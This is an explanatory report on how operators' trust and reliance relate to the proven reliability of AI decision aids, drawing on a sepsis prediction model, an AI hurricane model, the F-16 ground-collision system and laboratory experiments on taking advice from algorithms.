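# Trust in AI decision aids and the evidence of reliability behind it

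## What do reliability, trust and reliance mean for an AI decision aid?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a forecast, warning, diagnosis or recommended action to a person, the operator, who decides what to do with it. Weather forecasters, doctors, pilots, military planners and office workers use these aids. People often expect operators to trust an aid only after it has worked well in practice. Testing that expectation requires clear definitions, because people use "reliable" and "trusted" to mean several different things.

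The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American medical-records company Epic Systems, is meant to help hospitals detect sepsis early. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. The model's second version, which Epic released in 2022, uses data from a patient's record to produce a score between 0 and 100, updated every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

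The model calculates a score, the hospital sets the threshold at which that score triggers an alert, and the clinician decides whether to treat the patient. Suppose a patient's score rises overnight from 18 to 27. If the hospital has set its threshold at 25, the value that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, an alert appears on a clinician's screen. The clinician can then examine the patient, order a blood culture, start antibiotics, or dismiss the alert. With a threshold of 35, the same score would not have triggered an alert.

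### Reliability for a task, a setting and a type of error

The reliability of a decision aid is how often it gives acceptable output for a stated task under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, adopts a similar international definition, in which reliability holds only "for a given time interval, under given conditions".

The sepsis model's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that advice in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. This excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. To catch 60% of the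 remaining cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, 13% of the warnings at Michigan were correct, compared with 25% at Emory.

A warning system can miss a real case or raise a false alarm, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off a warning, and specificity is the share of non-cases that don't. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often each occurs. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the same aid in 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 96.7% of those stays while missing every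 case of sepsis. The actual model, with a sensitivity of 62.0% and a specificity of 87.6%, was correct for roughly 87% of them.

How often a warning is right depends on both error rates and on how rare the event is:

share of warnings that are right = (sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

The table applies this to 1,000 hospital stays. The middle rows keep the overall error rates and change only how common sepsis is. The last two rows use the rates that Tuttle and colleagues measured in their youngest and oldest patients.

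| Per 1,000 stays (counts rounded) | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, measured | 33 | 20 | 13 | 120 | 14.5% |
| Same error rates, sepsis in 0.7% | 7 | 4 | 3 | 123 | 3.4% |
| Same error rates, sepsis in 7% | 70 | 43 | 27 | 115 | 27.3% |
| Under 34, measured | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 22.9% |
| Over 69, measured | 70 | 47 | 23 | 299 | 13.7% |

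If the error rates stay fixed, making sepsis rarer lowers the share of correct warnings from about one in four to about one in thirty. In the real age groups, however, sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest patients as in the youngest, yet warnings about the oldest were less likely to be correct. This was because the error rates also differed between the groups. Nearly a third of the oldest patients without sepsis set off an alarm, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the youngest. The model also missed almost two in three sepsis cases among the youngest. A clinician who knew only the hospital-wide figures would have misjudged the warnings in both groups.

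An alert from this model is therefore a reason to check a patient, but it falls well short of a diagnosis. It raises the chance of sepsis from 3.3% to 14.5%. The absence of an alert lowers the chance to about 1.5%, which is somewhat reassuring, but 13 of the 33 sepsis cases are among patients with no alert.

The 14.5% figure depends on judging each hospital stay only once. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, only about 4% of the warnings were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly count is probably closer to what a clinician on a ward sees.

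All these figures also need a ground truth, the independently established right answer used to score each output. For sepsis, that answer is less certain than the term suggests. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if the patient had received cultures and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis does not appear as a case. They also acknowledge that such labels agree imperfectly with physicians' own review of the records.

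### Attitude, behaviour and permission

Trust, in the stricter sense, is the operator's attitude or belief that the aid will help in an uncertain situation. Operators rely on the aid when they follow its output or act without checking it. Permission is an institution's decision that people may use the aid for certain purposes and under certain rules. The word "trusted" can refer to any of the three. A hospital manager who calls a sepsis model "trusted" may mean that the hospital has approved it. A psychologist would more likely mean that the nurses believe in it, and an engineer reading the usage logs would more likely mean that they act on it.

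An operator can trust an aid and still not rely on it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) points out that operators who intend to use a system may lack the time to engage it, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that this is more likely on hard tasks. The aid makes more visible errors on them, which lowers trust, but the operator also struggles with them and may keep relying on the aid, sometimes when unaided judgement would have done better.

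Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance, and found that the correlation between them across people was on average quite low. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the link as generally positive but widely varying in strength. A survey in which nurses report high trust in the sepsis model is therefore weak evidence about what they do when an alert appears.

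Permission to use an aid is even more independent of its reliability. Some institutions do require proof. The UK Ministry of Defence, as quoted in *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, requires its AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable". But by August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version of the sepsis model, although, according to Wong and colleagues, nobody had yet published an independent test of it across several centres. Some evidence did exist, including Epic's own tests at three sites.

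That decision did not oblige any clinician to believe an alert. Lee and See mention paper mills that brought in automated controllers, which operators then rejected. The mills had permitted the controllers, but the operators neither trusted nor relied on them. A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot that the hospital has not approved would be relying on an aid, and perhaps trusting it, without permission. Institutions can also grant partial permission. The Boston hospitals were running the sepsis model in a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which it scored live patients but the clinical teams did not see its output. A field trial goes further by letting operators see the output and act on it in real work.

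Reliability, trust and reliance influence one another. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. A nurse may well trust an alert in the same way because her hospital has approved it. Her trust is reasonable if the approval rested on good evidence about patients like hers, but less so if the hospital relied on the vendor's figures. Different people also need different evidence. Writing for people who test defence systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) argue in *Developing AI Trust* that an operator mostly needs to know what a system can do and when to expect it, whereas the public may care more about whether the system is fair.

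### Trust that matches the aid

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, information and experience shape an operator's beliefs about the aid, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and the operator acts on that intention if workload, time and other constraints allow. What the operator then sees of the aid shapes their later beliefs.

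Calibrated trust rises and falls with the aid's actual reliability. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capabilities justify, and it leads to misuse, or overuse. In Lee and See's example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Distrust is less trust than the system's capabilities justify, and it leads to disuse, or underuse, as in the paper mills. In a related pattern called automation bias, people follow an aid when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In another, algorithm aversion, they reject an aid's advice even though it is known to be better than the alternative.

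An operator whose trust in an aid is about right on average can still trust it too much or too little in particular cases. Lee and See therefore add resolution, or how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, or whether that trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A clinician with good resolution would trust an alert about a 25-year-old differently from one about an 80-year-old. A clinician with good specificity would discount a score from the first hour if the blood count had not come back.

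The Patriot missile system, an American air-defence weapon, shows how poor specificity can cause harm. In automatic mode it was more than a decision aid, because it engaged targets unless the crew stopped it. Razin and Alexander recount that in the 2003 Iraq war it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Its perfect record against ballistic missiles was not evidence that it could tell a missile from a friendly jet. Pre-war testing had covered a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated paths, while the war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features absent from the tests. This was distribution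 shift, a difference between the cases an aid was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on.

An operator can have well-calibrated trust in an aid and still not know whether to act on a particular alert. Raees and Papangelis distinguish such trust from appropriate reliance, the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice case by case. A clinician who knows that one alert in seven is right still has to find out which one, and this checking takes time and skill. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff at the four health systems would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours.

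In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to calibrated trust as a general standard. They argue that calibration presupposes a known right answer, a stable way to measure performance, and a decision whose goals and options are already settled. They imagine a hiker who asks an aid for the shorter of two paths as a storm approaches. The aid answers correctly, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the answer was warranted, but asking which path was shorter was the wrong question. This objection has limited relevance to a sepsis alert, since doctors broadly agree on what counts as a correct alert. It matters more for an aid that recommends a course of treatment or a military plan, where people may disagree about the goal itself. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful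 for well-defined problems.

### Whether trust waits for proof, and whether it should

The expectation that trust follows proof contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is the factual claim that trust does wait for proof. Testing it requires comparing the date and quality of the evidence with what operators believed, what they did and what their institutions allowed, and the answer may differ for each. The sepsis model already counts against any general rule that institutions wait for proof before allowing an aid to be used. Lee and See give a reason to doubt that operators wait for proof before trusting an aid. They hold that trust rests on information about an aid's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers gave it. Only performance is a track record, so an operator who has read a convincing description of an aid's purpose may trust it from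 the first day.

Whether to wait for more evidence before trusting an AI aid depends on the risks and benefits of waiting. NIST advises organisations to weigh the relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits before they deploy a system, and they need to include the risks of delay. Wong and colleagues found that the second sepsis model beat the first at every site and on every measure. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of its warnings were right, against 7% to 14% for the first model. A hospital already using the first version would have kept the worse model until early 2026 if it had waited for independent multicentre proof. But the study did not measure whether either version saved lives, so the better scores do not show that patients gained from the early switch. The harm an error could do matters as much as the harm from delay. A false sepsis alert usually takes a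 few minutes of a clinician's time, so a hospital can reasonably accept that risk on weaker evidence than an army needs before it lets a missile battery engage on its own.

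## Does operators' trust grow as an aid proves itself in use?

Operators' trust seems to grow with a system's record when they can watch that record build up. The best evidence from real work comes from forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who began using an AI model in 2025, and American F-16 pilots, who have flown since the mid-2010s with a system that stops them from hitting the ground. Both groups started with doubts and became more confident. Neither case can show on its own that the record caused the change, but laboratory experiments that vary an aid's reliability help to test whether reliability affects trust.

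### Hurricane forecasters and the DeepMind model

The National Hurricane Center forecasts the track and strength of tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Every six hours its forecasters compare the output of many computer models and issue an official forecast for up to five days ahead. The older models mostly solve physical equations for the atmosphere, which takes a supercomputer several hours. Google DeepMind's AI model instead learned patterns from past weather and hurricanes, and it runs in minutes. It produces an ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions.

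The National Hurricane Center's staff and outside partners checked the new AI models' forecasts before its forecasters began using them as one source of guidance among several. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of "learning and building trust in the new tools". In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says forecasters first used the models operationally in late June 2025.

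Norcross (2025), in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*, recalls that many people dismissed AI models as mere pattern matching at the start of that season. In August, Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) published scores from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, showing that the DeepMind model had the best track and intensity forecasts for Erin over the first three days. In October, a week before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, the models disagreed about where it would go, and the DeepMind model was one of those that got it right, according to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). The Center's forecasters cited the model as a reason for their confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. They predicted that it would reach Category 5, the strongest class, from the moment it became a Category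 1 hurricane, which they had never done for any earlier storm, according to Freedman (2025) in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

After each season the Center scores every forecast against its "best track", a reconstruction of where each storm was and how strong it was. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the real one. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill, which compares the error with that of a simple baseline:

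skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For tracks, the baseline is a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and past storm behaviour but has no information about the rest of the atmosphere. A forecast no better than this baseline has a skill of 0%, and a perfect forecast has a skill of 100%. In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline's two-day forecasts missed by an average of 191.0 nautical miles. The official forecast missed by 49.2, a skill of 74%, and the DeepMind model by 41.4, a skill of 78%.

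The table uses figures from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues published for the Center in March 2026. The report scores the average of the DeepMind model's runs and compares it with the official forecast on the same occasions. A minus sign means the model's error was smaller.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic forecasts compared | Official track error (nautical miles) | DeepMind track error (nautical miles) | DeepMind against official, Atlantic | DeepMind against official, eastern Pacific |
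|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 20.4 | 19.6 | −4% | +2% |
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | −15% | +1% |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | −16% | −6% |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | −18% | −14% |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | −2% | −27% |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | +3% | −22% |

Cangialosi and colleagues say the model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours, but its error was 15% to 18% smaller at most of those ranges, which is a fairly large lead. The sample was small. The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts that year, but the model was not available for the first two storms, and many storms did not last long enough to test a five-day forecast. Forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart also tend to have similar errors, so there were fewer independent tests than forecasts. The eastern Pacific provides a partial check. The model also led there, but mainly at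 four and five days, where it had no real lead in the Atlantic.

The model had less of an advantage on wind strength. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had a smaller average error at 12 hours (6.1 knots against 7.1), the model had a smaller one at 48 hours (12.3 against 13.1), and they tied at 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast had the smaller error at every range.

Hogsett says that verification over many storms shows the official forecast to be the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That is wrong for tracks in 2025, according to the Center's own scores. It fits the three seasons from 2023 to 2025 better, when the official Atlantic track forecast had roughly 5% more skill than the best single model. That comparison leaves out the DeepMind model, which did not have a three-year record.

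Forecasters could also see the model's output before they issued the official forecast, so the two were not independent. If they had simply copied the model, the two errors would have been almost equal. The gap suggests that over the season they gave the model only part of the weight, which was reasonable given its short record. Norcross writes that by the time of Melissa the Center was "routinely deferring" to it. In slides about that storm, NOAA, the Center's parent agency, rates the model's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. That fits his account, although two good forecasts made separately would also have been similar.

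In 2026 the Center gave the model a more formal role by adding it to some of its consensus aids, which combine the output of several models. By 6 September the model's five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. These part-season figures pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, came in October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026), while the eastern Pacific had ten over the season. The 2026 figures are therefore mostly evidence of the model's strength in the Pacific.

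Forecasters also care about how consistent a model's forecasts are from run to run, which average error doesn't measure. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest track error, but its predicted track kept jumping about. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The Center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. This supports the part of Hogsett's claim about consistency.

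A good record on one task may not carry over to another. In 2025 an AI model from the European weather centre predicted hurricane tracks better than the centre's conventional model did, but it had no skill at predicting intensity and greatly underestimated how strong storms would become, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have made serious mistakes. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third when applied to 2025 storms, but the correction does not yet cover the ensemble that forecasters find more useful.

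At the Center, the model was tested before operational use and joined the consensus aids after a good season, as one would expect if trust follows proof. But the evidence about trust itself consists of public remarks, such as Hogsett's comment to Freedman that forecasters were growing more accustomed to trusting AI output, and does not include a survey of the forecasters. The Center's scientists had also worked closely with Google's engineers on the model, and people may trust a tool more readily if they helped to make it.

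### F-16 pilots and a system that takes control

The US Air Force surveyed its operators over three years about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). The system takes control of the aircraft, so it is not a decision aid, and it does not use machine learning. The study is therefore evidence about how trust in a machine changes, but it can't show whether people would follow an AI's advice.

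Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and checks whether that path hits the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. Engineers designed it for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who trust it enough to leave it on.

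Earlier ground-collision systems only gave warnings, and pilots often turned them off because so many warnings were unnecessary. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the Auto-GCAS team tried to avoid this problem. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The team concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. The system's errors about its position, the terrain and its own manoeuvre all had to fit within that margin.

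The people who tested the system came to trust it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its pull-up matched the way they had learned to fly. Two arrow-shaped marks on their display moved together as a recovery approached, so the manoeuvre did not surprise them. The engineers told Niedober and colleagues that they started with "healthy skepticism" and came to trust the system as the test data arrived.

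Ordinary F-16 pilots had not taken part in those tests. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises how their views changed between 2015 and 2018.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust | highly variable, moderate at best | moderate to high | very high and universal |

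In the first year pilots knew little about the system, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off, although one early save raised trust. In the second year pilots passed around a video of the system saving a student, which Lyons calls the "tipping point". By the third year the video was "kind of legendary", and another save, involving a student and an instructor, had removed the remaining doubts.

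The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, around two-thirds of pilots had never felt the system take over, even in the year when trust was universal. Much of their trust must have come from videos and other pilots' stories. A video of a save is good evidence that the system can work, but it doesn't show how often it fails. Pilots also had some direct evidence from flying many hours without the system interfering. Since false alarms mattered so much to the test pilots, these uneventful flights may have built as much trust as the saves did.

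The system had some unwanted activations. Pilots grew more concerned about a new type in the second year, and a fix was still pending in the third. Trust rose nonetheless, and Lyons notes that by then pilots could understand and predict the problem and do something about it themselves.

Other changes, including training, could also explain the rise in trust. In the second year, instructors had pilots practise with a related function that lets them trigger the recovery manoeuvre themselves, and by the third year the system was part of the pilot curriculum. The system's design changed too, because the researchers passed pilots' comments to the engineers. The respondents may also have been different people each year. The number surveyed fell from 142 to 77, and if sceptical pilots had moved on or stopped answering, average trust would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Lyons gives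 no trust scores, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

The system's record still looks like an important cause of trust. Lyons names performance as the main driver of trust in the second year, and trust became universal before the nuisance fix arrived. The effect of training is harder to separate from that of the record, because part of the training let pilots feel for themselves what the system would do.

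### Experiments that vary reliability

Experiments can settle what the field cases leave open, because researchers can give similar people aids that differ only in how often they are right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them to pick out the ones they had seen. In each of 40 trials, participants made a choice, saw an aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was right.

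By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The groups started with a similar general willingness to trust automation, so the difference in reliability is the likely cause of the gap in trust.

A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the circumstances, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so one failure cancelled out nearly three successes. At those rates an aid would have to be right about three times in four to keep trust steady, which may explain why the 70% group ended so far below the others.

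A person who kept track of the aid's average accuracy would show this imbalance too, so it is not necessarily a sign of prejudice against machines. If someone expects an aid to be right 80% of the time, a success exceeds that expectation by 20 percentage points and a failure falls short of it by 80. If they adjust their estimate in proportion to these gaps, it will fall four times as far after a failure as it rises after a success.

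Other reactions were harder to justify. When participants first chose correctly and the aid then gave a wrong recommendation, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but only 3.7 if it was right. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Participants also gave the aid more credit for a correct recommendation when their own first choice had been wrong. The F-16 pilots may have reacted similarly, since the events that impressed them most were rescues of pilots who could not save themselves.

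In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) gave 22 US Army drone operators a task closer to real work than picture recognition. Each flew a simulated one-hour mission with an aid that flagged possible enemy vehicles for the operator to confirm or reject. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half. The two groups did not differ on two standard trust questionnaires, but on a single question, operators with the more accurate aid were more likely to say that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain.

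The experiment is weak evidence either way. Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 participants and a large effect, a difference of one standard deviation between the two groups' average trust. They tested only 22 people, 11 in each group, and measured an effect less than a fifth of that size. Groups that small could easily miss a moderate effect. They also found that reliability mattered most to the most tired operators, but that analysis split the 22 people into six groups averaging fewer than four people each. Earlier research better supports the idea that reliability matters. Wilson and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, in which a system's performance generally affected trust more than its users' characteristics did.

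### Conditions that let a record build trust

In the cases where trust clearly grew, operators found out quickly whether the system had been right. A forecaster can check a 12-hour track forecast the same day, and participants in Yang and colleagues' study got their answer within seconds. The outcomes were also easy to judge. People can agree roughly where a hurricane went, and a video of an aircraft pulling up just above the ground needs little interpretation. Feedback on sepsis alerts is much less clear. If a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and recovers, the clinician may never know whether the alert was right or the patient was never in danger.

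Each aid's task also stayed much the same. The DeepMind model predicted the track and strength of one storm after another, and Auto-GCAS was used only to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. Past performance was therefore a reasonable guide to the next case, though it would have been less useful if the forecasters had started using the model to predict tornadoes.

Errors damaged trust less when operators could explain them. Lyons notes that technical information and knowing the cause mattered after the early Auto-GCAS errors. A pilot who knows why the system pulled up too early can expect the same error in the same situation and still trust the system elsewhere. Hurricane forecasters have less information of this kind. Franklin told Freedman that AI models are "kind of a black box", because they are not tied to physics and it is hard to tell how they reached an answer. The ensemble partly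 makes up for this, since a wide spread among its runs lets forecasters see that a particular prediction is uncertain even when they can't say why.

Many decision aids do not meet these conditions. A military planner who follows an aid's recommendation never sees how the rejected plan would have turned out, so even years of use may not show whether the advice was good.

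## Why do people rely on unproven aids and reject proven ones?

Hurricane forecasters could watch the DeepMind model's record build up, but most people who use AI aids don't have a record like that. Many office workers use AI output without checking it, and hospitals and armed forces have adopted aids before outsiders could examine how well they worked. People also reject advice from aids they have seen outperform them. The claim that trust comes only after proof therefore fails in several settings, though not always for the same reason.

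### Workers who use AI without checking it

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, with partial funding from the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it (42% at least sometimes and 24% only rarely). More than half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

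At least a fifth of the whole sample also used AI regularly while being wary of trusting it, since 66% were regular users and 54% were wary. Gillespie and colleagues think employees' trust probably fell to a more realistic level as more of them encountered AI errors. If so, employees did adjust their trust to the tools' record, but they still used the tools more.

Newer surveys had similar results. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of about 1,000 American workers reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it. In another survey of 1,000 American users, described in HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*, only 17% said AI could run with minimal human involvement. Although the two surveys had different respondents, together they suggest that many workers believe in checking AI output but do little of it. In a third survey,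 reported in Lichtenberg's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026), 90% of workers felt confident using AI but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try.

These numbers need some caution. The company behind the first of the newer surveys sells an AI résumé builder, and the one behind the third sells software that helps staff use such tools. None of the questions establishes what the output was for, and sending an unchecked contract may be much riskier than sending an unchecked thank-you note. Some workers may also have checked a tool many times before they stopped. The surveys are good evidence that people often skip checks, but not of how often that was a mistake.

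Training does not clearly solve the problem. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees with AI training reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without it. This measure includes breaking company rules as well as skipping checks, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to evaluate output regularly (53% compared with 40%). They may check carefully on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

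### Pilots whose trust did not predict their behaviour

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared what 17 US Army aviators said about automation with how they used it. Each aviator managed four simulated flight tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes, and could hand any of the tasks to the automation. The automation was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two. The aviators answered one trust questionnaire before they began and another after each trial.

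Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation, and they used it about as much at 70% accuracy as at 90%. The type of task made a much larger difference. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When the system prompted them to hand over a task, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high.

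The study is small, and it tested automation that took over tasks rather than a decision aid. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Still, the result fits the low average correlation that Patton and Wickens found across many studies. The aviators' scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time they used the automation, so a busy pilot who accepted help was usually right to do so.

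### Experiments on taking advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people reject proven aids. In five experiments, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, watched a person make them, saw both, or saw neither. Some of the forecasts predicted how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the person.

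Here, proof of the model's reliability reduced trust in it, which counts against the idea that proof produces trust. The model was better than the human forecaster but still made errors, and participants seem to have judged those errors more harshly than a person's. Dan Adika, the head of the software company WalkMe, similarly told Lichtenberg that if an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a person 10%, people will still focus on the AI's mistake. However, the experiments gave participants an all-or-nothing choice after only brief experience with the model, whereas a forecaster at the National Hurricane Center can give a model partial weight and adjust it over a season.

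Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 70 kg, hears the advice "80 kg" and settles on 75 kg, the weight of advice is 0.5, because they moved halfway toward the advice. In one experiment, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph. They gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

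The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and they were mostly comparing it with other people's judgement. Their preference for the algorithm shrank when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. People may therefore start out fairly willing to listen to an algorithm, even without proof that it works, and become less willing when they see it make mistakes or feel sure of their own skill.

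Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied the question using a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training. In some trials, participants received no advice.

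In the nine-country study, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to follow wrong advice, and those who knew more were less prone. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger for a fairer comparison with the cadets.

| | Matched public, surveyed in 2022 | West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
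| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed their answer, adviser "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as matched members of the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Stated trust again predicted behaviour poorly, since the cadets said they trusted AI slightly more than the public did but followed it less.

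Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets better calibrated, but the study's design makes this hard to establish. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance with two possible answers, so anyone who stuck to their first answer would have looked well calibrated, whatever their reasons. The cadets also had more reason to stick to their answers than the public, whose practice scores were close to guessing. The two surveys were three years apart, during which AI chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

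The cadets' response to the testing label is more informative. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, so they seemed to care about proof. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the claim of testing had no connection with the adviser's performance. Buyers of real AI tools could easily be swayed by such a claim too.

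The experiment provides less evidence about rejection. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials with AI advice. Since only half of those trials contained correct advice, that would mean people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion in either group.

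### How a good record can weaken checking

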